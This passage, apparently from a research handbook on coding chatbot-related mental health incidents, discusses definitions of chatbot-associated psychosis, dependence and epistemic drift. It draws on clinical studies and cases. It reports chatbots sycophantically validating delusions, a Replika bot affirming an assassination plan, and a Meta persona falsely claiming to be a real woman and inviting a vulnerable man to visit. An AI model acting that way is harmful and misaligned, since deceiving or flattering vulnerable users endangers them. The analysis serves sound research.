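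This shows that a chatbot can adapt to a paranoid user in an unhelpful way. It is much weaker evidence of how a real person would respond, because the "user" was software following a prompt, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge.

Augustin and colleagues accept folie à deux as a metaphor but reject it as a category. In the classic form, one partner already has the delusion and passes it on, whereas a chatbot has no beliefs and usually elaborates on an idea the user brought. Nielsen and Osler add that the comparison treats the chatbot as if it were psychotic. A more literal case would be a woman who never opens the app but comes to share her husband's belief in his chatbot's prophecies. Her case would need a separate code because she had no exposure to the chatbot herself.

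### Should anyone say "AI psychosis"?

Nielsen and Osler argue that "AI psychosis" does not name a new disorder. They first object that the term covers too much. Writers apply it to people who were already ill and to people who were well, and to experiences ranging from contact with angelic beings to love for a chatbot. One definition they criticise, by Yeung and colleagues, includes any "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use. Under that definition, an anxious person who worries more and sleeps less after using a chatbot would have AI psychosis, even though they know they are anxious. This is a strong objection to loose definitions, but it does not apply to a definition that requires psychotic symptoms.

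They also object to grouping cases by content, and think grouping by form does not help much either. A survey of press cases by Morrin and colleagues found mainly messianic beliefs, beliefs in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic delusions. Psychiatrists have long seen messianic and romantic delusions in many disorders, and they diagnose from the whole pattern of symptoms. Anyone proposing a new diagnosis would have to answer this objection. It matters less for an incident category that groups events by what the person was exposed to and when, as drug regulators group events that follow the same medicine.

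The variant "AI-induced psychosis" has a different problem, because it implies that the chatbot caused the illness. Nielsen and Osler compare it to "job loss psychosis", a name that would make one stressful event the whole explanation. They also argue that if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people, clinicians would probably be seeing many more cases, given how many people use chatbots. This is a good reason to doubt that the effect is common, but it doesn't rule out rare cases. Some medicines, for example, seriously harm only one patient in many thousands.

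Supporters of a provisional label mostly accept that the condition is not a new disorder. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary, calls it a modern form of a familiar illness but adds that interactive chatbots make it easier for a delusion to find support. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) and *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, use "AI-associated psychosis", which Pierre also prefers. Hudon and Stip keep "AI psychosis", but only as a descriptive label.

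Tong and colleagues use the term "AI-induced psychosis" but explain that they do not mean "induced" causally. This seems a poor choice, because database labels often appear without their explanations. Some writers prefer "AI-associated delusions", since most reported cases involve delusions and few involve hallucinations. That term is more precise for most cases, but it excludes someone who started hearing voices during heavy chatbot use. An incident form can keep the broader term "psychosis" and record each symptom separately.

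Nielsen and Osler themselves see some political value in the alarming term, because it draws attention to companies' responsibility for their products. They suggest that public anger about sycophancy led OpenAI to make ChatGPT less agreeable, although the company made it friendlier again within weeks after users complained. Journalists and campaigners may reasonably want a term that attracts attention, but "chatbot-associated psychosis" is better for coding incidents in a database because it does not assume a cause.

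### The four roles

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed dividing the cases by what the chatbot did. Flathers is a software engineer, Roux has lived experience of schizophrenia, and Torous is a psychiatrist. Their abstract, on the website of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, defines four roles for the chatbot and gives four cases, but doesn't match the cases to the roles. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, Torous used the Windsor Castle case as an example of the chatbot as co-author. The other pairings in this table are inferences from the definitions.

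| Role | What the chatbot does | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Precipitates new symptoms in a previously healthy person | A father asked about pi, spent more than 300 hours with a chatbot and developed delusions about formulas that could alter reality |
| Amplifier | Worsens psychiatric symptoms that already exist | An Australian woman's early psychotic symptoms worsened when a chatbot validated her beliefs |
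| Co-author | Takes part in developing a harmful narrative | A man broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow after an AI companion encouraged his assassination plan |
| Object | Becomes the focus of delusional beliefs | A Florida man grieved for a lost ChatGPT persona and died in an encounter with police |

The Florida man appears to be Alexander Taylor from incident 1106. Under this scheme, his case would no longer have the same label as the cases of users who received advice to stop their medication.

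The roles are useful because they suggest different responses. Torous describes a person who is developing schizophrenia and starts to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot is the object of the delusion, and taking it away would probably not stop the illness. He contrasts this with a patient who was managing an existing illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot kept them awake all night. In that case, the chatbot is an amplifier, and limiting its use might help a lot. He thinks catalyst cases are very rare and hard to prove, especially from media reports.

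However, one case can fit more than one role because the roles are defined by different criteria. "Catalyst" and "amplifier" depend on how well the person was beforehand, "co-author" on how the story developed, and "object" on what the delusion is about. For example, a chatbot might worsen a patient's existing paranoia, help him write a long account of the supposed plot against him, and become a character in that plot. A coder who had to choose one role would leave the others unrecorded.

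The boundary between catalyst and amplifier is also unclear. In the abstract, an amplifier worsens "pre-existing psychiatric symptoms", but in the interview Torous speaks of patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Someone with long-standing anxiety might have their first delusion during heavy chatbot use. This case does not quite fit the abstract's definition of a catalyst, because the person was not healthy before, and it does not fit the interview's definition of an amplifier, because they had never been psychotic.

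The Windsor Castle case shows how much a report's wording can matter. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 569* says that a Replika chatbot both urged Jaswant Singh Chail to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II and affirmed his plans. Urging suggests that the chatbot pushed him towards the crime, while affirming suggests that he brought the plan to the chatbot. "Affirmed" is the safer word because, in the exchanges Nielsen and Osler quote, the chatbot called the plan "very wise" and said it was "impressed" that he was an assassin.

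### The Vanderbilt study

Bergson and colleagues applied the four roles to real patients. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions. Torous, in Boston, had expected a wave of such patients after reading the news but says it never came.

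The researchers searched progress notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI. The search covered 578,058 records from 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and two raters then read the notes and discarded irrelevant matches. The raters sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups. They agreed on 86.1% of their ratings, and a third researcher settled the rest.

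| | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | AI in a delusion, no recorded chatbot use | Neutral chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| Women | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| Previously in a psychiatric hospital | 16 | 22 | 14 |
| Unspecified psychosis | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| Schizophrenia | 7 | 5 | 8 |

Bergson and colleagues call only the first group "AI psychosis". The 28 patients make up 0.013% of the 215,712 people who received mental health care at the centre. This is not the risk of psychosis among chatbot users, because nobody knows how many of those people used a chatbot or how many were never asked. Comparing the 28 with the 17 neutral users doesn't give the risk either. It would suggest that chatbots worsened psychosis in 62% of psychotic patients who used them, but clinicians have much more reason to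 record a patient's chatbot use when it causes trouble than when it doesn't.

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and they named ChatGPT in their notes for 15. Bergson and colleagues note that GPT-4o was known for sycophancy but say their study cannot show that it was the cause. Chatbot use was also growing over the same period, and clinicians were probably learning to ask about it.

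The diagnoses also varied. Besides schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and unspecified psychosis, three patients had brief psychotic disorder, and one each had psychotic depression, schizophreniform disorder and substance-induced psychosis. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many reported cases are short illnesses that begin suddenly and clear up within weeks. The three cases of brief psychotic disorder only weakly support this idea. Some of the eight patients with unspecified psychosis may also fit this pattern, but only follow-up would show that.

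Two raters then gave each of the 28 patients one of the four roles.

| Role | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier | 18 |
| Object | 6 |
| Catalyst | 3 |
| Co-author | 0 |
| None of these | 1 |

They agreed on 83.3%, and a third researcher again broke ties. Bergson and colleagues do not report kappas. If the raters used each category about as often as it appears in the final results, kappa would be roughly 0.79 for the three groups and 0.68 for the roles. Both values are good by the standards of the DSM-5 field trials, but all the raters worked on the same study, and Bergson and colleagues note that nobody has clinically validated the rating system.

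The number of amplifier cases depends on how the raters defined the term. Of the 28 patients, 18 were amplifier cases and 17 were in a first psychotic episode, so at least seven were both. Because these patients had no earlier psychotic episode on record, they would not count as amplifier cases under the definition Torous gave in the interview. The raters presumably treated early or milder symptoms as pre-existing, which is reasonable but requires judging from notes whether those symptoms began before the chatbot use.

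The small number of catalyst cases is also less informative than it looks. Twenty-five of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication, so no more than three could have been "previously healthy" in the strictest sense. Psychiatric records rarely include people who were completely well before using a chatbot, unless they later became ill enough to need psychiatric care.

### Does "object" overlap with "content only"?

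The six object patients and the 28 content-only patients had similar delusions involving AI. The main difference is that the notes recorded chatbot use that worsened psychosis for the six and no chatbot use for the 28. But a patient who believed an AI was reading his thoughts would be put in the content-only group if nobody asked about ChatGPT, even if he had talked to it every night. If six of the 28 had unrecorded chatbot use that worsened their psychosis, the object group would double.

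Some signs suggest that the groups really do differ. The content-only patients were older, and fewer were in a first episode. Older people may be less likely to use chatbots, which would explain why these patients had delusions about AI without any chatbot use. But clinicians may also be less likely to ask older patients about chatbot use, which would produce the same pattern.

The definitions have another gap. Bergson and colleagues required chatbot use to have worsened the psychosis, but a chatbot can be the object of a delusion without making it worse. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot only to draft emails and believes that the company behind it has implanted a chip in her. Her chatbot use is neutral but her delusion is about AI, so she only partly fits each of two groups. An incident form can avoid this problem by asking separately whether the person discussed the symptoms with a chatbot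 and whether the delusion was about AI.

### Why were there no co-authors?

Even if the raters could have spotted every case, finding no co-authors among 28 patients is compatible with a true share of up to about 12%, using a standard 95% confidence interval.

They also probably could not have spotted every case. Bergson and colleagues define a co-author as developing harmful narratives "through iterative dialogue", and the evidence for that is in the conversation. A clinician is more likely to write in a progress note that a patient "uses ChatGPT, which agrees with his beliefs". A rater can identify an amplifier from that sentence, but not how the narrative developed from one message to the next.

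The rule of one role per patient makes this worse. A chatbot that helps a person with existing symptoms elaborate a delusion over several weeks is both an amplifier and a co-author, but a rater with only clinical notes will find the amplifier role easier to support. Augustin and colleagues, who draw on press reports and studies of chat logs, treat joint construction as a defining feature of AI-associated delusions. The difference probably comes largely from the sources, and Bergson and colleagues themselves call for studies that include chat logs.

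### The Danish study

Aarhus University's *New research* describes an earlier study that took a broader approach. Researchers, including the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, searched psychiatric records in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. The search covered 53,974 patients and more than ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025.

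The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two assessors read the notes separately, discussed disagreements and concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11, suicidality or self-harm for six and eating disorders for five. The other categories, including mania, had fewer than five patients each, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from giving exact numbers. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their illness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

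The 11 patients with delusions represent about 2 in 10,000 of those screened, compared with 1.3 in 10,000 in the Vanderbilt group, but the two rates measure different things. Under the Danish instructions, a case counted if a chatbot might have stimulated a delusion or been its object, even without a diagnosed psychotic disorder. The Vanderbilt team required that diagnosis and separated AI-related content from chatbot use. The Danish search could also miss notes that mentioned only another product by name.

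The Danish researchers say that clinical notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, an automated AIM entry about the study, omits this caution and states in its explanation that chatbot use has "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. The entry also describes "a study of 54,000 Danish mental health patients", which a hurried reader could take as the number affected. It is a composite report about at most 38 possible cases, and should not be counted as either one case of psychosis or 54,000.

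### A working case definition

An event counts as chatbot-associated psychosis if the account supports all three of these facts:

1. The person had a delusion, hallucinations or severely disorganised speech.
2. The symptoms began or became worse during a period of chatbot use.
3. The person discussed the symptoms or their subject matter with the chatbot, and it replied.

The third fact does not require the chatbot to have agreed with the user's belief. A case in which the chatbot repeatedly told the user to see a doctor would still meet the definition. If only harmful replies counted, coders would have to settle part of the question of cause before recording the event. The form can record separately whether the replies supported or challenged the belief, and an assessor can then grade the chatbot's contribution.

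The levels of certainty are the same as for other chatbot harms, from direct records of every fact at Level 1 to a detailed account alone at Level 3.

| Level of certainty | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 | A psychiatrist documents a delusion, and a dated chat log shows it growing during conversations about it |
| 2 | A hospital letter confirms psychosis, and the patient's wife describes the conversations she read on his phone |
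| 3 | A sister describes her brother's beliefs, when they began and what the chatbot told him |

Many of the 28 Vanderbilt patients would probably reach Level 2, because clinicians recorded their psychosis but the researchers had no chat logs. A news story that only says a man "suffered AI psychosis" belongs at Level 4, which does not count as a case.

Coders should exclude an event if the evidence shows one of the following:

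- The person held an unusual idea but could still seriously doubt it, or shared it with an established religious or cultural community.
- The person loved a chatbot or thought it was conscious, with no other sign of losing touch with reality.
- The person was knowingly writing fiction or playing a role.
- The person had mania without psychotic symptoms.
- The delusion was about AI, but the person had not used a chatbot.
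- The person used a chatbot only for unrelated tasks.
- The person took on the delusion from a chatbot user without using the chatbot themselves.

The form should record earlier psychosis, drug use, sleep loss and bipolar disorder so that the causality assessment can consider them as possible causes. Cases with these factors should still be included, because excluding them would leave out the people whom chatbots may be most likely to harm.

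The hardest cases will often involve people who were already ill. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic, but after six weeks he had improved only a little. By then he was spending most evenings alone with an AI system, and his parents said he had become more secretive. His delusions clearly came first, so the case meets the definition only if they grew worse during the chatbot use and he discussed them with the chatbot. Limited improvement is not worsening, and a teenager may become secretive for many reasons. A coder should mark worsening as "undetermined" unless a new belief, a firmer conviction or a dangerous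 act can be dated to those evenings.

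## Chatbot dependence

Neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, lists a disorder of chatbot use. Coders therefore have less diagnostic guidance than they do for psychosis, and reports use "dependence" to mean several things. The examples in this section are invented.

| Meaning | Example | Is it harmful in itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A novelist spends six hours a day revising drafts with a chatbot | No |
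| Practical reliance | An accountant can no longer write a difficult email without one | Only if she loses a skill that she needs |
| Emotional attachment | A widower says goodnight to a companion app and would miss it badly | No |
| Physiological dependence | A patient's body has adapted to an opioid, so she becomes ill if she stops suddenly | Not always, and chatbots have no known equivalent |
| Addiction | A student keeps trying to give up all-night chats, fails each time and has to repeat the year | Yes |

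As an incident category, chatbot dependence means impaired control over chatbot use that continues despite harm to the person's life. Other writers use the word more loosely. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026) applies "dependence" to frequent use and feeling a need to use chatbots, even without loss of control or clear impairment, and keeps "addiction" for something more severe. But "addiction" suggests an established diagnosis. Since neither word is ideal, a database should show its definition beside the incident count.

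### How psychiatry confused the word

In 1987 a revised edition of the DSM adopted "dependence" as its term for what most people call addiction, partly because it sounded less stigmatising. Pharmacologists already used the word for the body's adaptation to a drug, which causes withdrawal symptoms when the drug stops. Someone who takes opioids for cancer pain can be dependent in this sense without craving the drug or losing control over their use of it. Some doctors saw withdrawal symptoms in such patients, concluded that they were addicted, and withheld pain relief the patients needed.

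DSM-5 dropped the word "dependence" from its diagnoses in 2013, when it merged "substance abuse" and "substance dependence" into "substance use disorder". Under its criteria, clinicians do not count withdrawal or tolerance (needing more of a drug for the same effect) when a patient takes a medicine as prescribed. ICD-11 still uses "dependence" for alcohol and drugs.

### Gaming disorder as a precedent

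The nearest recognised condition is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization included in ICD-11 in 2018. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, describe its three main features:

- The person has impaired control over gaming, for example over when to start, how long to play and when to stop.
- Gaming takes priority over other activities.
- Gaming continues or increases despite negative consequences.

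The pattern must also cause significant distress or impairment, for instance at work or in the family, so frequent gaming alone does not qualify. The pattern normally has to last 12 months, though six can be enough in severe cases.

DSM-5 lists a similar condition, Internet gaming disorder, only as a subject for further research. *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder* gives its nine proposed criteria, which include withdrawal, tolerance, deceiving others and gaming to escape a bad mood. ICD-11 requires none of these four. Musetti and colleagues point out that deception and escapism are also common among keen players who are not addicted.

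Critics objected that the diagnosis could turn an ordinary hobby into a disease. According to *Internet gaming disorder behaviours*, they also argued that excessive gaming is often a symptom of another condition, such as depression or anxiety. Musetti and colleagues cite a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore in which problematic gaming looked more like a consequence of mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder than a separate illness.

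According to *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder*, supporters reply that defining a disorder doesn't imply that most players have it, and that the definition gives clinicians a framework for helping those who come to harm. This answers the worry about hobbies well, because a keen player who still sleeps, works and sees friends does not meet the impairment requirement, but it doesn't answer the argument about symptoms. Follow-up, one of Robins and Guze's five tests, has not resolved the dispute either. In another study that Musetti and colleagues describe, the diagnosis had changed within a year for 60.4% of the participants who had it, possibly because many had mild problems.

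The argument about symptoms matters less for an incident database, since a man who loses his job because he cannot stop talking to a chatbot has been harmed whether or not his chatbot use is a symptom of depression.

### Do the criteria fit chatbots?

Impaired control is the criterion that best fits chatbot dependence. A news story or court filing might describe someone who deletes an app and reinstalls it the same night, or who repeatedly breaks a limit they set for themselves. Coders need to check why the person failed to cut down, because many jobs and courses now involve chatbots and the person may have had to keep using one.

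Priority over other activities is harder to judge. Gaming usually takes time from something else, but a student may be using a chatbot to do her coursework. A lonely person may also have had few activities for the chatbot to replace. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal conversations. Several had no affordable therapist, and one could not pay $200 for a session. Vecchione and colleagues warn that apparent over-reliance may reflect a lack of other support. A coder should therefore look for an activity the person gave up. This criterion is the weakest even for gaming. In an international survey of experts, loss of interest in other pursuits was the only ICD-11 feature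 whose validity they could not agree on.

Continued use despite harm can also be a misleading sign of dependence. Vecchione and colleagues' participants worried about dependency and privacy but kept using chatbots, partly because the alternatives cost too much. Accepting a known risk can be reasonable for someone with few options. To meet this criterion, a person has to keep using the chatbot after actual harm, such as a warning at work for missed shifts.

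A twelve-month minimum is long when companies may replace their chatbots several times a year. With a shorter minimum, reviewers could identify cases sooner, but they would also count brief enthusiasms and people going through a bad few weeks. The form should therefore record how long the problem lasted.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) is the best-known experiment on chatbot dependence. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

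Their measure of emotional dependence covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. They defined problematic use as excessive, compulsive use with bad consequences. People who spent more time with the chatbot had worse results on all four main outcomes, after adjustment for their starting scores.

| Outcome at four weeks | Range of scale | Coefficient for daily time |
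|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |

Participants chose how long to talk, so these figures do not show whether heavy use caused dependence or resulted from it. The same uncertainty applies to psychosis. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether average changes in loneliness came from the chatbot or from something else, such as the season.

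The trial also provides little evidence about the cases that reach an incident database, such as people who chat for hours and lose jobs or sleep. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Emotional dependence averaged 1.45 after the first week, near the bottom of the scale.

Random assignment supports some comparisons between designs. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people using either voice became less emotionally dependent than people using text (coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the expressive one). But the voices also led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for an effect of the treatment can distort the comparison.

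Daily time spent with the chatbot was more strongly linked to emotional dependence in the non-personal group, whose prompts covered subjects such as history and technology, than in the open-ended group. Coders should not assume that only companion apps and intimate conversations can lead to dependence.

### Sycophancy and the wish to return

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether flattery makes people more likely to return to a chatbot. Across three experiments with 2,405 participants, they compared replies that endorsed a person's behaviour in a dispute and replies that criticised it. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

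People who received the endorsing replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more. In the live conversations, they rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher than the other group did.

That rating is the main evidence for the word "dependence" in the title, but it measures a preference. Cheng and colleagues did not follow participants to see whether they returned to the chatbot or whether they could stop using it. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, as they acknowledge, so some of the 13% may come from people disliking a chatbot that told them they were wrong.

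Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives a further reason for caution. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants were more willing to return for advice than those who thought the reply came from an AI. If willingness to return measured dependence, people would be even more dependent on a human adviser than on an AI.

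The results still matter for prevention because developers have a commercial reason to keep a chatbot agreeable if people prefer it that way. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that this agreeableness may particularly affect socially anxious people, who can talk to a chatbot without risking rejection and may then avoid the human contact that would help them recover. This is a plausible route to dependence, but researchers cannot test it with a single conversation.

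### What the scales measure

Researchers have produced many questionnaires on chatbot dependence in a short time. These four have some of the better published evidence behind them.

| Scale | Questions | What it covers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, loss of control, impairment | 1,040 Taiwanese adults, then 391 adults in a Turkish version |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Loss of control, withdrawal, mood change, negative effects | Chinese college students |
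| AIDep-22 | 22 | Emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, and loss of control | Students |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Trust, compulsive consultation, difficulty managing without a chatbot | Several groups, including university students |

In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their scale from interviews and theories of problematic internet use. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a critical review, reports high internal consistency for this scale and AIDep-22, meaning that people who agree with one statement on a scale tend to agree with the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, ranges from 0.87 to 0.92 for widely used scales. But the review finds that the scales measure overlapping, non-identical things, and that researchers still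 need to show what the scores predict.

A total score on AIDep-22 can hide the difference between heavy use and impaired control. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives sample statements from the scale, which include delegating nearly all academic tasks to AI and failing to reduce its use for long. A student could score highly on the first kind because AI saves time, yet have no difficulty stopping. Researchers who want to study impaired control should report that part of the scale separately.

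*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies and divides the research into compulsive use, cognitive over-reliance and emotional dependence. It finds that many studies across the field define one of these and measure another. One questionnaire combined difficulty in stopping, a preference for using ChatGPT to find information, and the statement "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend".

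Vasiliu also identifies a circular argument, because several scales adapt questions about smartphone or social media addiction. High scores will therefore resemble those addictions whether or not chatbot dependence works the same way. Vasiliu cites critics who see "ChatGPT addiction" as a moral panic and find no convincing evidence of impaired control or functional impairment.

Prevalence estimates depend heavily on these choices. Vasiliu reports that 17% of a large group of Chinese adolescents scored as dependent on AI on a short scale adapted from smartphone research, and 24% did a semester later. A survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe found addictive use in 33%. OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance among ChatGPT users uses another definition. These percentages cannot be converted into incident counts, because a questionnaire score does not describe a particular event. In the Chinese study,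 anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but not the reverse, which gives some support to the argument that dependence is often a symptom.

The eight-question scale has no clinical cut-off, as *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* notes. A report that gives only a high score should therefore not count as a case.

### When GPT-4o disappeared

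In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a model already known for sycophancy, from ChatGPT. Many users protested online. Some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner, while others complained that the new model had disrupted the way they wrote or worked. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and users protested again.

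Replika users had reacted similarly when the company removed erotic role-play from its companion app. Vasiliu describes a study of their Reddit posts, which expressed grief, anger and a sense of loss, and compares these reactions to withdrawal.

Grief is better evidence of attachment than of addiction. A woman may be distraught for weeks when her closest friend moves abroad, but nobody would conclude that she had lost control over the friendship. Complaints about a spoiled work routine suggest practical reliance. Neither reaction shows that the person had been unable to stop using the chatbot or that using it had been harmful. The posts came from people who cared enough to write, so they don't measure how many users felt this way.

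A coder can still record serious harm after such a change. If a user is hospitalized with suicidal thoughts because a company deleted their companion chatbot, that is an incident, and the sudden withdrawal is part of the exposure. It counts as dependence only if the account also describes impaired control and damage from the earlier use.

### The man who went to meet "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey, exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta offered on Facebook Messenger. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the chatbot repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. He had survived a stroke years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In March 2025 he set out to meet "Billie" although his family begged him not to. He fell while hurrying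 to catch a train and died three days later.

His death does not fit under dependence because it did not follow from a pattern of use that he could not control, although he was attached to the chatbot and ignored his family. The messages totaled only about a thousand words. He made one disastrous journey, and Reuters described no failed attempts to stop and no gradual damage to his life from the conversations.

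His existing cognitive impairment helps explain why he believed the chatbot. The chatbot deceived him by repeatedly claiming to be human and gave him a destination, and he would almost certainly have stayed at home otherwise. The best record would therefore be an accidental death after deception by a chatbot, with cognitive impairment listed as a risk factor. None of the four mental health categories covers this, so the form needs a way to record deception separately. Classifying the case as "dependence" would also lead investigators to consider limits on hours of use, which would not have helped him.

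### A working case definition

An event counts as chatbot dependence if the account supports all four of these facts:

1. The person used chatbots on most days for at least a month, and the account gives some idea of how much.
2. The person could not control the use, for example because attempts to cut down failed.
3. The use damaged the person's work, education, health, sleep, finances or relationships.
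4. The use continued or increased after the damage had become apparent.

The first fact has no minimum number of hours, because two hours of chatbot use a night can ruin one person's sleep while another person works with a chatbot all day without trouble. The one-month cut-off is provisional. Priority over other activities is worth recording but not required.

The third fact involves a limited judgement about cause, because a depressed man might lose his job whether or not he used a chatbot. Coders should look for a specific connection, such as shifts missed after nights of chatting. The causality assessment separately addresses whether the chatbot's design encouraged the use.

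| Level of certainty | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 | Account logs show months of nightly use, dated messages record failed attempts to stop, and a university's records show the missed examinations and warnings that she ignored |
| 2 | An employer's letters document missed shifts and warnings, and the man describes in detail his hours of use and his attempts to stop |
| 3 | A mother gives a detailed account of her son's nightly use, his failed attempts to stop and the school year he lost as it continued, but has no records |

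Coders should exclude an event if the evidence shows only heavy use, practical reliance, love for a chatbot or grief at losing one. They should also exclude heavy use that occurred only during a manic episode, as clinicians do for gaming disorder. The form should record depression, anxiety and loneliness, but these are not reasons to exclude an event.

This definition will miss some people who were harmed. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two sisterly characters and dropped the romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. Vasiliu's summary includes no failed attempt to stop, and the quick change suggests the man had some control. A coder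 working from that summary should mark control as "undetermined" and leave him out of the dependence count, but still record the harm to his sleep and work.

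## Epistemic drift

Epistemic drift occurs when repeated conversations with a chatbot gradually weaken a user's adherence to shared standards of evidence, but not to the point of delusion. Suppose a retired teacher has always checked health claims with her pharmacist. After four months of discussing her tiredness with a chatbot, she treats its agreement as proof that she has a rare mineral deficiency, and takes her normal test results as a sign that the laboratory is careless. This is not chatbot-associated psychosis, because she can still imagine being wrong, or dependence, because she could give up the chatbot without much trouble.

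### One term, several meanings

Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues brought the term "epistemic drift" into the debate about chatbots and psychosis. In their 2025 preprint, *Delusions by design?*, they warned that chatbots might "reinforce epistemic instability". The next year, in *Lancet Psychiatry*, they described epistemic drift as a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures" (quoted in Nielsen and Osler). Nielsen and Osler add signs such as trusting the chatbot over outside sources, or finding mainstream knowledge irrelevant compared with a private understanding developed with the chatbot.

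Other writers use the term more loosely. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) applies it to gradual shifts in "what feels true or plausible", and acknowledges that some people would call the same change "expansion". Shah and Morrin use it for the process that entrenches a delusion. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "cognitive drift", which includes changes in what a person regards as adequate evidence.

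An incident database has to choose one definition of epistemic drift. Defining it as a change in "what feels true" would include anyone who has changed their mind, and Shah and Morrin's usage overlaps with psychosis. A change in a person's standards of evidence is a narrower and more practical test, because documents sometimes show how the person checked claims at different times.

Morrin and colleagues also suggest a possible mechanism for drift, which treats a chatbot's replies as testimony, like a friend's report of something the user did not see. How far a statement shifts someone's beliefs depends on how reliable the speaker seems and how firmly the person already believes otherwise. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, keeps a steady personality and usually agrees may come to seem very reliable, so each reply shifts the user's beliefs a little further. No experiment has yet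 tested this theory over months.

### What drift is not

If a chatbot had told the teacher something false about minerals and she had believed it until her pharmacist corrected her, she would have made a simple error, but her way of checking would still have worked.

Persuasion can change a person's beliefs without changing their epistemic standards. Morrin and colleagues cite live debates in which GPT-4, given a few basic facts about the other person, had about 81% higher odds than a human debater of shifting their opinion. They also cite trials in which conversations with a chatbot lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. If coders counted every change of mind after a chatbot conversation as epistemic drift, they would include the people in those trials whose beliefs moved closer to the evidence.

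*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) distinguishes delegating research from offloading a belief. Someone who asks a chatbot to collect arguments about a policy, and then decides for herself, has delegated research. She has offloaded the belief if she accepts a conclusion mainly because the chatbot endorsed it, acts on it and goes on relying on it. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks where to buy groceries, goes to the expensive supermarket the chatbot suggests and becomes a regular there. The newcomer has offloaded a belief but may not have drifted, because their standards of evidence may be the same as before. The teacher could drift without offloading anything if she did all the research herself while the chatbot praised every step.

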